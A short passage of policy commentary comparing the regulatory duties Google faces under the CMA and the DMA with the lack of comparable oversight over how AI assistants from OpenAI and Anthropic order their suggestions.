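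Regulators have more power over Google than auditors have over any assistant. Google must send the CMA regular compliance reports and explain any commercial information it leaves out of its public notices. Under the DMA, a gatekeeper must show that its measures work. OpenAI and Anthropic have no equivalent duty for the order of their suggestions. Companies could still face penalties under consumer law for false promises about ranking, but someone would first have to discover that the promises were false.
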